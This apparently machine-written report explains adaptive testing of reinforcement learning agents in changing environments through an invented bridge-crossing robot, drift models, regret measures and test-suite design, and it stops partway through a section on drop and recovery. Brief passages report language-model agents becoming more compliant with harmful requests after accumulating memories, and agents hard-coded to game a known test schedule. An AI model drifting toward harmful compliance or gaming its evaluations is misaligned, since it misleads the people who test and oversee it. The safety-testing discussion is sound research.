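# Adaptive testing of reinforcement learning agents in changing environments

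## Environments that change and the agents tested in them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, its environment responds, and a numerical reward measures how well the action served the task. Engineers use the method to control robots, time traffic lights, manage stock and recommend products. They test an agent before releasing it, and the results hold for the conditions they tested. When conditions later change, for example because roads ice over, motors wear or customers change their habits, an agent that passed every test can start to fail. Adaptive testing is a group of methods for catching such failures, in which testers choose each new test based on earlier results or on what they have observed of the environment.

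### Decisions, policies and returns

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) defines an MDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) and a reward function R(s, a). The transition function gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action.

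A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It can be a table or a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. Many tasks come in episodes, which begin in an initial state and end after a number of steps. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this number the horizon. The return is the total reward over an episode. Because transitions are partly random, the same policy can earn different returns in different episodes, so researchers compare policies by their value, the expected return from a given starting state. Tasks with no natural end need a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k and keeps the sum finite.

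An invented example illustrates these terms. A delivery robot has to reach the far side of a river. It can cross a bridge of three steps, each of which is safe with probability θ, or take a long road. Crossing the bridge earns 10, falling earns 0, and the road always earns 6. Each trip is one episode, and the robot's only decision is which route to take at the start. It gets across the bridge only if all three steps hold, so the bridge's expected reward is 10 × θ³. This is 8.57 at θ = 0.95, well above the road's 6, but falls to 5.12 at θ = 0.80, which makes the road the better choice. The two routes are equal when θ³ = 0.6, at θ ≈ 0.843. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) uses a grid world with a similar choice, between a near goal with many holes around it and a farther, safer one.

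### When the rules change

So far, θ has been fixed. Padakandla lists fixed transition probabilities P and rewards R among the assumptions under which standard reinforcement learning algorithms converge to the best values. In a non-stationary environment, P or R changes over time, which breaks that assumption.

Padakandla describes such an environment as a family of MDPs with the same states and actions but different transitions and rewards. At certain moments, the change points, one member of the family gives way to another. If the first change point never arrives, the result is an ordinary MDP. At the other extreme every step is a change point. Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NS-Gym*, which presents a software toolkit for such environments, put the change into a parameter instead:

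P(s′ | s, a, θ), with θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), t)

Here θ is an environment parameter, such as friction or mass, that determines how the environment responds at time t, and f is the rule by which θ changes, which may involve chance. Keplinger and colleagues give the waiting time between changes its own distribution, so the probability of a change can depend on how long the current value has lasted, as with a part that wears out.

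In the bridge example, suppose t counts trips and f subtracts 0.01 from θ after each one. Starting from 0.95, θ reaches 0.84 after eleven trips, and the bridge is then worth 5.93, just less than the road. A different f leaves θ at 0.95 for fifty trips and then sets it to 0.80. Both are examples of drift, which means any change in θ over time, and in both the robot should eventually switch to the road. A robot that switches late loses almost nothing at first if the change is gradual, but if it is abrupt, the robot loses an average of 0.88 per trip from the first trip after the change.

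### Kinds of drift

Keplinger and colleagues classify drift by what changes, how it changes, whether the agent can detect the change, and whether it has access to the new value.

An environment can change in its transitions, as when a floor becomes slippery, or in its rewards, as when a customer stops wanting something they used to like. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) lists several other sources of change, including the sensors and the meaning of the actions. For example, after a wiring fault, the command "left" may steer a robot to the right.

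Drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, and each form requires a different use of past experience. Run and Ding point out that an agent should forget quickly after an abrupt change, give more weight to recent data during a gradual one, and keep its old experience when changes recur. A river bridge that weakens every winter and dries out every spring is an example of recurring drift. An agent that does well there may owe its success to memory, and could still be slow to adapt to a bridge that breaks once.

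Keplinger and colleagues distinguish detecting a change from knowing what changed. In their example of a frozen lake, an agent moves in its intended direction only with some probability, and that probability changes. The agent may receive a message that the ice is different without learning by how much. It may learn the exact new value but have no time to train a new policy. Or it may receive no message and have to infer the change from where it slides. The physical change is the same in all three cases, but the tests are very different. Run and Ding observe that if a clean signal announces every change, success mostly shows that the agent can use the signal. Our robot gets no signal. If θ drops from 0.95 to 0.80, its only evidence is that falls rise from about 14 to about 49 in every hundred crossings, and a robot that has settled on the road gets no evidence at all. "Dormant drift" is a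 convenient label for a change that leaves no trace in the data the agent's current policy produces.

Environments also differ in when they change. If θ drifts only between episodes, it stays constant during each trip, so the robot may face a different bridge each morning, but the bridge won't weaken while the robot is crossing it. If θ drifts within an episode, the bridge can weaken at the robot's second step, after it has chosen its route. A setting in which all change falls between episodes is called a contextual MDP, which Keplinger and colleagues treat as a special case of the non-stationary MDP. Gazi and colleagues, who write about systems that interact with people, describe slower changes from one deployment to the next. Within a few years, health technology and its users can change so much that the old states, actions and rewards no longer relate to each other as they did.

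### How much change: the variation budget

Any claim that an agent copes with drift has to come with a statement of how much drift. If an environment could redraw all its rules at every step, past experience would be worthless and no agent could do well. Theorists therefore put a cap on the total change, the variation budget. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the simplest form, in which one adds up the distances between successive versions of the environment:

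VB = dist(M₂, M₁) + dist(M₃, M₂) + … + dist(M_T, M_(T−1))

The bound on an agent's dynamic regret then grows with this number. Dynamic regret is the return the agent loses compared with always using the best policy for the current θ. Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first such bound for the general reinforcement learning setting, and it covers both gradual and abrupt change.

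The budget measures the length of the path that θ travels. Suppose distance is the largest change in any single transition probability. A jump from 0.95 to 0.80 then uses 0.15 of the budget. Fifteen steps of 0.01 use the same amount, although they give the robot far more time to react. A drop to 0.80 followed by a return to 0.95 uses 0.30, even though the bridge ends up as it was. So a budget limits the total amount of change but not its speed. Lecarpentier and Rachelson limit the speed by assuming Lipschitz continuity, which means that the environment can change only by a bounded amount per unit of time. A limit of 0.01 per trip would allow the fifteen small steps but rule out the sudden jump.

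Papers also differ in how they measure distance. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, keep separate budgets for rewards and for transitions. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds up the largest differences between consecutive episodes. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does the same, measuring each difference as the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities for a state and action, and then adds the results over the steps of the episode. The single drop from 0.95 to 0.80 adds 0.30 to this measure at each step, because safe steps become rarer by 0.15 and falls more common by 0.15. The total for a three-step episode is 0.90. Two papers can therefore report budgets of 0.15 and 0.90 for the same event. The measure also leaves out differences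 between steps of the same episode, so a bridge whose third plank is always weaker than its first has a variation of zero if the bridge is the same on every trip.

### Agents that stay the same and agents that learn

The effect of drift on an agent depends on whether the agent can still change. After release, a frozen agent neither updates its parameters, the numbers set by training, nor adapts through memory. Gazi and colleagues cite an agent that defeated champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it in simulation and then deployed the policy as a fixed controller. Gazi and colleagues say this worked partly because the essentials of the game hardly vary from race to race.

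A learning agent keeps changing its behaviour in response to experience. It may update its parameters, as do the health applications that Gazi and colleagues describe, which decide when to send a prompt to someone's phone, observe the response and adjust later decisions. Or its parameters may stay fixed while it learns through context. The policy then receives the current observation along with a record of limited length, which can hold recent actions and their rewards, older episodes or summaries, and its actions change as the record changes. To check whether a model really learns this way, Run and Ding propose giving it the same observation with two different records and seeing whether its actions shift in the direction the records imply and earn more reward as a result.

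Run and Ding call the model inside such a system frozen because its weights don't change. For a tester, the system is still a learning agent, since it may behave differently after the environment changes. Its memory can also delay its response to a change. A long record of safe crossings when θ was 0.95 continues to favour the bridge for some time after θ has fallen.

Frozen and learning agents need different tests. A frozen robot that always takes the bridge is right whenever θ is above 0.843 and wrong whenever it is below, regardless of the order of the trials. The order can decide the result for a learning robot, because a tester who measures it over twenty trips at θ = 0.80 also gives it twenty trips of practice.

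### Test cases, pass criteria and suites

In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) define a test case as a starting state together with a key that fixes every pseudo-random event in the simulator. Running a policy from that state produces a trajectory, the full record of states, actions and rewards. A pass criterion (a "test oracle" in software engineering) maps the trajectory to pass or fail. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) similarly treat the initial configuration of the environment as the test case, for example the speed at which a cart starts to roll. They change nothing after the agent's first action, to keep the scenario authentic, so their tests exclude drift within an episode.

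Pass criteria need as much care as test cases. "The robot did not fall" is a poor criterion because, at θ = 0.95, a robot that chooses correctly still falls into the river on about 14% of trips. Testers can instead judge the decision itself by checking whether the robot took the route with the higher value, but only if they know θ. Betten and colleagues point out that a test case that no sequence of actions can pass gives no information about the policy's quality. In a changing environment, a case can become impossible to pass between runs.

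### Four test designs

Test designs for these agents differ in whether θ moves during the test and in what determines the next trial.

| Design | Does θ change? | What determines the next trial? | On the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests in an unchanging environment | Not during a run | A list written in advance | 100 trips at θ = 0.95 |
| Scheduled drift | Yes | A drift schedule written in advance | 50 trips at 0.95, then 50 at 0.80 |
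| Tests that adapt to the agent | Only if the testers vary it | The agent's earlier behaviour | The robot chose well at 0.95 and badly at 0.80, so the next trips are at 0.875 |
| Tests that adapt to the observed environment | Yes, outside the testers' control | Measurements of the environment | An inspection puts θ at 0.88, so the next trips are at 0.88 |

Testers usually use fixed tests. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) describes this practice as running the agent for a certain number of episodes, each in a randomly generated configuration. The configurations may vary widely, but neither the agent's failures nor later changes in the environment affect which ones are generated. With scheduled drift, testers change the environment by a rule written beforehand, regardless of what the agent does.

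Adaptive testing concentrates on situations where a particular agent looks weak. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment and the agent to score candidate configurations by how likely the agent is to fail in them, so that testers can try the most suspicious first. The resulting tests fit one policy, which matters to a team that trains several. Betten and colleagues note that it is unclear how relevant such a suite is to any other policy, and they select cases that at least one of a set of policies passes and many of the others fail, then reuse them as a fixed suite.

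The remaining design comes from software that runs for years in changing conditions. In *Automated Generation of Adaptive Test Plans for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Fredericks and Cheng tested a simulated network that keeps copies of data on distant servers. If a disk loses part of its capacity, their method lowers the capacity that the test expects. If the disk fails, the method drops the test until someone replaces the disk. In *An Adaptive Testing Approach Based on Field Data*, Silva, Caldas and colleagues (2025) adapted tests for a set of body sensors that monitors a patient. When a sensor switches off, the test cases leave it out, and when the sensors move to a different patient, the pass criterion changes to suit that patient's health. Neither system was a reinforcement learning agent, so applying the design to such agents is an extrapolation.

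Adapting pass criteria to the environment is also risky, because if the criteria loosen whenever conditions worsen, the system can end up passing whatever it does. To guard against this, Fredericks and Cheng exempt safety tests from adaptation and run them every time with their expected values unchanged.

Researchers use "adaptive" for both of the last two designs. Lin and colleagues discuss adaptive random testing, an established technique that places each new test far from earlier ones that exposed no failure. It responds to test results, but θ can stay fixed in the simulator throughout. Silva and colleagues use the word to mean responding to changes in the patient or the sensors. A team that reports "adaptive testing" of its robot may therefore have searched hard for the robot's weaknesses on a bridge that stayed at 0.95 the whole time.

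## What a fixed test suite cannot show

The argument against relying on a fixed test suite has four premises. A pass covers only the conditions the testers sampled. Drift can carry the agent outside those conditions after release. Tests that reset the environment between episodes miss faults that depend on the order and timing of changes. And a learning agent may no longer behave as it did when tested. If these premises hold, a robot can pass every test and still fail later, even if the tests contained no errors. However, some of these problems come from how testers usually build fixed suites, and testers could correct them while still using fixed tests.

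### Conditions outside the sample

Suppose testers send a frozen robot that always crosses the bridge on 100 trips at θ = 0.95, and pass it if it averages at least 6 per trip, which is what it would earn by taking the road. Its expected average is 8.57, so it is almost certain to pass. If the testers add 100 trips at θ = 0.80, its expected average there is 5.12 and it usually fails. It still has about a 5% chance of passing, because it can make 60 or more safe crossings out of 100 by luck when the expected number is 51.

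Betten and colleagues rule out testing every condition because there are too many possible states. Yet the hope of thorough testing is a main argument for freezing an agent. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that deployed agents should keep learning, and they address the objection that engineers can exhaustively test a fixed policy, list its failure modes and establish the limits of its performance before release. They reply that the environment changes by itself, the agent's own actions change it, people revise the goals, and situations arise that training never covered.

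Their Rusting Pendulum experiment shows the effect on a small scale. An agent must apply torque to swing a hinged rod upright while friction in the joint grows roughly with the square of time. The agent learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps without resets. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copied its policy and ran the copy with learning switched off. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the learning agent. On the rusting pendulum, the copies got worse as friction grew because they had never learned to apply enough torque, while the learning agent stayed close to the best possible performance. The same trend appeared across 30 runs.

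The experiment shows only that a test of any copy on the day it was made could have been accurate and still a poor guide to its later performance. It gives no evidence that a learning agent is safer. The task is a toy, with drift designed to make old policies outdated, and Behdin and colleagues say that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

Drift that the agent causes is harder to put on a list of test conditions. Suppose the robot is heavy and each crossing lowers θ by 0.001. If it always crosses, θ falls from 0.95 to below the break-even value in 107 trips, but if it always takes the road, θ stays at 0.95. Two agents in the same test can therefore face different environments, and testers can reproduce this only if the simulator includes the wear.

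### What resets remove

Most test suites return the environment to a starting state after each episode. These resets let researchers sample an agent's behaviour repeatedly from controlled conditions, as Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*. But a reset can also refill resources, undo the agent's changes to its surroundings and move it out of a bad position. The agent's actions before the reset then have no effect on what it meets afterwards.

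*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced a benchmark for agents that learn with little human help, had already warned that episodic tasks hide the effort that resets require and that algorithms developed on them can perform poorly once the resets stop. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) offers the explanation that resets keep agents near the start and the goal, so they visit a narrower range of states.

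Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured what happens when mistakes become permanent. In one task, a simulated robot arm moved an object across a table to a goal that the researchers placed progressively closer to the edge. If the object fell, the arm could not recover it. As the margin shrank, the share of test runs that ended this way rose from 0.10 to 0.95 for agents trained without resets, but stayed at zero for agents trained with them. The researchers then added a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table just as often, but no run ended in permanent failure, so the cause was irreversibility and not a harder task. One exception was an agent in a navigation task that planned with a learned model of the environment. It eventually found a fast route through the trap and avoided permanent failure.

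Shaik and Venkataraman explain the general pattern with a product. If an agent has probability ε(τ) of entering an irrecoverable state at step τ, its chance of surviving t steps is

(1 − ε(0)) × (1 − ε(1)) × … × (1 − ε(t−1))

If the risk never drops below some positive level, this product shrinks towards zero. Resets limit the number of factors in it. On the bridge at θ = 0.95, each crossing succeeds with probability 0.857. If testers put a fallen robot back on the bank, 20 crossings earn 171 on average, against 120 for the road. If a fall destroys the robot, it has a 4.6% chance of surviving 20 crossings, and its expected total is about 57. The bridge therefore looks better than the road with resets and worse without them, although θ is the same in both cases.

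Resets can also hide how slowly an agent adapts. Suppose a learning robot averages the rewards from all its past crossings and takes the bridge while the average is above 6. It makes k crossings at θ = 0.95, and then θ drops to 0.80. After n more crossings its expected average is

10 × (0.857k + 0.512n) / (k + n)

This falls below 6 when n is about 2.9 times k. If the drop comes after 7 crossings, the robot makes about 20 more before it switches to the road. If the drop comes after 68, it makes about 200 more. The first delay reduces expected reward by 17.6 and involves about 10 falls, while the second reduces it by 176 and involves about 98.

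Testers who restore the robot to its original state before every trip will never see this difference, because the robot crosses at both 0.95 and 0.80 whether it would have switched after 20 trips or after 200. They learn that it chooses badly at 0.80 but not how long it would keep doing so. Keeping the robot's memory between trips doesn't solve the problem if the testers shuffle the trips. With half the trips at each value, crossing the bridge earns 6.85 on average, so a robot that averages its rewards has no reason to switch.

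### An agent that has changed since its test

A test result can also go out of date without any change in the agent's program, as the averaging robot shows. If testers lower θ after 7 crossings, the robot switches in about 20 trips. After two months of safe daily crossings, the same program adapts far more slowly because its record is longer.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found a change of this kind in agents built on language models. The agents stored summaries of earlier tasks and retrieved the relevant ones for each new task, while their weights stayed fixed. The researchers ran the same safety tests before and after giving the agents experience of harmless tasks only. All seven models became less safe on all three benchmarks. For GPT-4o, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 37% to 50% on a web-browsing benchmark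 and from 21.2% to 29.0% on one with household tasks. For Claude-4.5-Sonnet, it rose from 17% to 23% on the browsing benchmark.

To test whether longer inputs caused the decline, the researchers also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on the browsing benchmark was 38% with these instructions and 51% with memories gathered during continuous use. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the memories' content, which was mostly ways of completing tasks and little about when to refuse. The researchers tested language-model agents without environmental drift, so the size of the effect may not carry over to robots. But the experiment shows that an agent's safety can change while its weights stay the same.

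Updating an agent's weights to improve performance often makes it much less safe on tasks it met earlier, according to *SafeAdapt* (2026), which proposes a way to keep policy updates safe. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) ties every safety claim about a robot to a specific policy, body and set of operating conditions. It says that after an update, engineers should work out which checks to repeat, and should test the new policy together with its safety monitor and fallback system.

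Repeating the checks doesn't guarantee a correct decision. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) studied agents that keep and revise material from their own experience. The validation used to choose between updates agreed with results on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time. Extra safeguards cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. They made the process more cautious but not more accurate. Caution can be harmful after the rules of the task change, because rejecting an update can leave the agent following a rule that no longer holds.

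### What a better fixed suite can cover

Testers could widen a narrow suite by running the robot at every value of θ from 0.70 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01. A robot that always crosses chooses wrongly at 15 of these 31 values, from 0.70 to 0.84.

Testers can learn a lot from a fixed suite about a frozen agent, whose behaviour doesn't depend on the order of the trials. If θ changes only between trips, they can predict the agent's performance under drift by adding up the separate results, without running a test in which θ moves. For example, a robot that always crosses earns an expected 685 over fifty trips at θ = 0.95 and fifty at θ = 0.80, which is 44 less than it would earn by switching to the road as soon as θ dropped.

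The method can miss failures that occur when θ changes within an episode. For example, a driving controller with a fixed policy might drive fast on dry roads and slowly on ice, and pass an episode on each. If the road freezes halfway through an episode, the car reaches the ice at a speed it would never have reached on a road that was icy from the start. Testing more values of θ doesn't produce this situation as long as θ stays constant within each episode.

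Procedurally generated levels, which a program assembles at random, have the same limitation. Run and Ding say that a benchmark is non-stationary only if the evaluator changes something while the agent is gathering experience, no matter how varied the levels are. They propose running an agent under one set of conditions, switching to another, and optionally switching back. Switching back can reveal that an agent recovered well from the first change only because it had discarded everything it knew.

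A fixed suite can contain such a schedule. Testers can decide in advance to run 50 trips at 0.95 followed by 50 at 0.80, keep the robot's memory throughout, and give every robot the same sequence. Behdin and colleagues similarly advise developers to deliberately introduce changes before release, such as altered rewards or distorted observations. The problem with resets is therefore a reason to stop testing in short, separate episodes, which testers can do with a fixed suite.

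A schedule written in advance can also be too short to show whether an agent will adapt. After 50 crossings at 0.95, the averaging robot needs 146 at 0.80 before it switches, but this schedule includes only 50. Its results therefore can't distinguish the robot from one that would never switch. Testers could extend the schedule, but they would need to know how long to make it.

Developers may also fit an agent to a schedule they know. A robot programmed to take the road from trip 51 onwards would get a perfect score without detecting anything. Run and Ding recommend schedules that the agent hasn't met before, but researchers often don't do this. In *Position*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025) describe how designers choose settings for Atari games by trying each one for 200 million frames, then report results over the same number of frames. An agent that gets only one lifetime in the real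 world can't have its settings chosen this way.

Fixed tests also do some things better than adaptive ones. Zhao and colleagues could measure the loss of safety only because they ran the same tests before and after. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends keeping a permanent set of tests drawn from past failures and incidents, and using it to block updates that reintroduce old faults. Comparing agents also requires running the same tests on each. If an adaptive method tests one robot mostly at 0.80 and another mostly at 0.875, their failure rates are weak evidence of which is better.

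### Cases that are hard for many agents

A common suite is only fair if its cases don't just target the weak points of one policy. The method that Betten and colleagues use to select reusable cases is called Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS). It takes candidate cases from any generator and runs a set of m trained policies on each one. The difficulty of a case x is then

difficulty(x) = (number of policies that fail x) / m, or 0 if all of them fail

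The second clause removes cases that may be impossible. With 15 policies, the highest score is 14/15, for a case that only one policy passes.

Selecting only the highest-scoring cases could produce thousands of versions of the same problem. MPTCS therefore sorts cases on a two-dimensional grid. One axis measures how much the policies' observations differ as the policies attempt the case, and the other measures the policies' confidence in their actions. MPTCS keeps only the most difficult case in each cell.

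The researchers tested MPTCS on simplified versions of four Atari games. They trained more than 100 policies for each game, and used separate sets of policies to select the test cases and to evaluate them. A policy failed a case if its game ended within ten steps. When candidate cases came from MPDFuzz, an existing tool that searches for failures of a single policy, 20 new policies failed more often on the suites MPTCS selected than on a suite selected with one policy. The difference was about 5 percentage points in Asterix, 17 in Breakout, 10 in Seaquest and 6 in Space Invaders. When candidates came from a genetic algorithm that already favoured generally difficult cases, the differences were 23, 15, 14 and 6 points.

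How well failures transferred from one policy to others depended heavily on the game. Cases that made one policy fail made only about 25% of the evaluation policies fail in Breakout, compared with about 88% in Space Invaders. A team therefore can't assume in advance whether tests written against last year's agent will be useful for this year's.

Many candidate test cases may also have been impossible to pass, since the share that at least one policy passed ranged from about 40% to about 90% across the games and generators. The grid increased variety in three of the four games and did slightly worse in Breakout. In Space Invaders, policies met about 31 distinct observations per test case with the grid, compared with 2.3 when the researchers took the 2,500 most difficult cases. The computation needed grows in proportion to the number of policies, while each added policy increases difficulty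 by less, so a very large set isn't worthwhile.

One training algorithm produced all the policies in these experiments, and a different kind of agent might have different weaknesses. Fixing every chance event in advance can also cause problems, as the bridge example shows. At θ = 0.95, about 14% of cases contain a step that is bound to fail. If 14 robots cross and one takes the road, each of those cases gets the top score of 14/15, although crossing was the right decision. In a task with a lot of chance, the method can therefore select cases where the agent was unlucky rather than cases where it chose badly. It also does not look for faults in adaptation, because it selects starting states and not sequences of change.

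### The critique of episodic evaluation

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, reject the approach of training an agent, stopping, and measuring the result over repeated episodes. They identify four habits behind it: researchers model the world as an MDP, aim to produce a finished object such as an optimal policy, judge it by its expected return, and use benchmarks made of episodes. Each habit supports the others. Anyone who wants an optimal policy needs an environment in which one exists, and repeated episodes make its return easy to estimate. The journal version, by Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), contrasts this approach with continual learning, in which the agent never finishes learning.

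Bowling and Elelimy propose replacing the MDP with a model in which the next observation can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent may never return to an earlier situation. They drop the division between training and testing, treating all past experience as training and all future experience as testing. They also call for benchmarks without resets, but don't supply any.

Their replacement for expected return compares the agent with altered versions of itself. Let φ be a rule that changes the agent's policy in a systematic way, such as "always take the road". The regret for not following φ, averaged over T moments, is

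regret(φ) = (1/T) × Σ [return over the next H steps with φ − return over the next H steps without φ]

The sum runs over the situations the agent reached. An agent is "hindsight rational" if this regret approaches zero for every rule in a chosen set.

The measure detects a robot that never adapts. If θ falls to 0.80 and H covers one trip, a robot that keeps crossing has a regret of 0.88 per trip for not taking the road, however long the test lasts. A robot that switches after 200 trips has an average regret of 0.176 over the first 1,000 trips and 0.0176 over the first 10,000. This average approaches zero, as it does for a robot that switches after 20 trips, so in the long run the criterion doesn't penalise the slower robot for its additional falls.

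Permanent failures cause a more serious problem. If a fall destroys the robot on its third trip, no later change of policy can earn anything, so every later term in the sum is zero and the average regret approaches zero. The criterion therefore counts the destroyed robot as rational. That may be acceptable in a theory of learning, where the question is whether an agent makes the best of its situation, but a safety test also has to assess whether the agent should have got into that situation. Behdin and colleagues point to a related weakness in long-run average reward, which can hide differences between agents when failures are irreversible.

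Bowling and Elelimy concede that their measure doesn't rank agents, because each agent meets its own sequence of situations, and that leaderboards may still need expected return. Safety teams also need a way to rank agents when they choose between two versions of a robot.

Testers also need about 300 independent runs, all without a disaster, to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs end in one. A single unbroken lifetime counts as one run, however long it is. Testers can reset everything only between runs, so that each run includes a long period of learning, one or more changes and all their consequences. If a run lasts 250 trips, 300 runs take 75,000 trips, which is feasible in a simulator but hardly with a real robot and river.

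The critique therefore applies to safety testing mainly where agents keep learning or where their mistakes have lasting effects. It is much weaker for a frozen agent, because the company releases exactly the finished policy, so it makes sense to test that policy as a finished product.

### Which faults come from fixity

The table sorts the faults by whether they escape separate episodes, a drift schedule written in advance, or both.

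| Fault | Separate episodes with constant θ | Drift schedule written in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The robot always crosses, even at θ = 0.80 | Found if the list includes 0.80 | Found if the schedule includes 0.80 |
| The robot takes 200 trips to switch instead of 20 | Missed | Found if the schedule is long enough |
| A fall destroys the robot | Missed if a reset restores the robot and the score ignores falls | Found if falls are permanent within the run |
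| The robot switches at trip 51 whatever happens | Missed | Missed if the change always comes after trip 50 |
| The robot chooses wrongly only between θ = 0.861 and 0.869 | Missed by steps of 0.01 | Missed unless the schedule includes such a value |
| The bridge starts to sway in high winds, which nobody expected | Missed | Missed |

Short episodes and resets cause tests to miss slow adaptation and permanent damage, but a fixed suite with long runs can reveal both. A finer list of test values would also find the narrow error between 0.861 and 0.869, but the number of trips needed rises quickly with the number of environment parameters. Testing 31 values for each of three parameters requires 29,791 combinations, or almost 3 million trips at 100 trips per combination. Choosing tests based on earlier results may find such an error with fewer trips.

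The swaying bridge is a different problem because testers can't list a condition they haven't thought of. They have to notice that the environment has changed and then write a new test. They may not see the change in the robot's own records, because the drift may be dormant.

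## Scoring an agent across a change

A test with a drift schedule records rewards from before and after the change. Testers often average all of them, but Run and Ding warn that this can hide the period when the change hurt performance. An agent that did well before the change may score well overall even if it fails afterwards, while another may recover from every change but earn less when the environment is stable.

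Suppose a test on the bridge lasts 200 trips and θ falls from 0.95 to 0.80 after trip 100. One robot always crosses. Another crosses until trip 120, 20 trips after the change, and then takes the road. A third always takes the road. An ideal comparator, which is given the current θ, crosses for the first 100 trips and then takes the road. The table gives their expected rewards, with totals rounded to whole numbers.

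| Robot | Trips 1–100 | Trips 101–200 | Total | Average per trip | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always crosses | 857 | 512 | 1,369 | 6.85 | 88 |
| Switches after trip 120 | 857 | 582 | 1,440 | 7.20 | 18 |
| Always takes the road | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 6.00 | 257 |
| Ideal comparator | 857 | 600 | 1,457 | 7.29 | 0 |

The permanent crosser has a higher average return than the road-taker, although it earns less after the change, 5.12 per trip against 6. It gains its entire lead in the first half and is 257 ahead at trip 100. The lead then shrinks by 0.88 per trip, so the road-taker would rank higher if the test ran for more than about 292 trips after the bridge weakened.

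### Dynamic regret

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, define dynamic regret over T steps as

regret(T) = E[ Σ ( f*(t) − f(t, π_t) ) ]

Here π_t is the policy the agent uses at step t, f(t, π_t) is the expected reward of that policy in the environment at step t, and f*(t) is the highest expected reward any policy could earn at that step. E is the average over chance events.

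The permanent crosser loses nothing through trip 100 and 0.88 on each trip afterwards, for a total of 88. The switching robot loses 0.88 on 20 trips, for a total of about 18. The road-taker loses 2.57 on each of the first 100 trips and nothing afterwards, for a total of 257.

It matters that the comparator is dynamic, because one restricted to a single fixed route would choose the bridge, which earns 1,369 over the whole test compared with 1,200 for the road. An agent that always crosses the bridge would have no regret against that comparator.

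If all robots follow the same schedule and don't affect θ, dynamic regret is the comparator's total return minus the robot's, so it ranks the robots in the same order as average return. Unlike average return, regret shows when the losses occurred, and a regret of zero means the robot did as well as the comparator. To measure how well a robot copes with change, testers should report regret before and after the change separately, since only regret after the change reveals the permanent crosser.

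### What a regret bound tells a tester

Many papers on changing environments prove an upper bound on dynamic regret and run few experiments or none. For most of the settings that Gerogiannis and colleagues discuss, the best achievable bound, leaving out constants and logarithms, is the smaller of

√(L × T) and Δ^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + √T

L is the number of changes plus one. Δ is the variation budget, defined here as the sum of the largest changes in any policy's expected reward from each step to the next. Multiplying Δ by eight doubles the term that contains it. Multiplying the length of the test, T, by eight multiplies that term by four, so its contribution to the bound on regret per step halves. But if the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, Δ grows along with T and the second expression grows in proportion to T, so the bound no longer implies that regret per step approaches zero.

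For the bridge, with rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the first expression is 20 (T = 200, L = 2) and the second is about 38 (Δ = 0.345). On the original reward scale, the first is 200. The robot that always crosses has a regret of only 88, so a guarantee that regret is at most 200 would not rule out a robot that never adapts.

Actual bounds also have constants, which can be enormous. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) introduced MASTER, a procedure that runs an ordinary learning algorithm over stretches of different lengths and restarts it when either of two statistical tests signals a change. Its regret grows at the best possible rate even if nobody tells it how much the environment will change. Gerogiannis and colleagues worked out the constants and found that the bound is at least

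24 × (log₂T + 1) × ln T × √T × (1 + 15 ln T)

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than T over T steps, so a bound above T is uninformative. This bound exceeds T until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴. For 200 trips, it is about 1.25 million, but a robot can lose at most 200. MASTER's two tests also provably can't detect any change in runs shorter than 1.24 billion steps. With the settings proposed for the simplest case, a repeated choice between two options like the bridge and the road, that minimum rises to 143 billion steps. In shorter runs, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random.

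An algorithm with a good bound can also perform poorly in practice. RestartQ-UCB, which erases everything it has learned at scheduled times, has a near-optimal bound, but *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports a wide gap between that theory and the algorithm's measured performance. Restarting when rewards fell, or keeping part of what the agent had learned, cut dynamic regret by up to 74% in randomly generated environments and up to 91% in one that is hard to explore. A bound describes how an algorithm's worst-case regret grows under stated assumptions, so it can't replace a measurement of one trained agent on one schedule.

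### The drop and the recovery

Measuring dynamic regret requires knowing the best policy at every moment, which is easy on the bridge and rarely possible for a complex robot. Testers can measure the drop at the change point without that knowledge:

drop = average reward over the last H trips before the change − average reward over the first H trips after it

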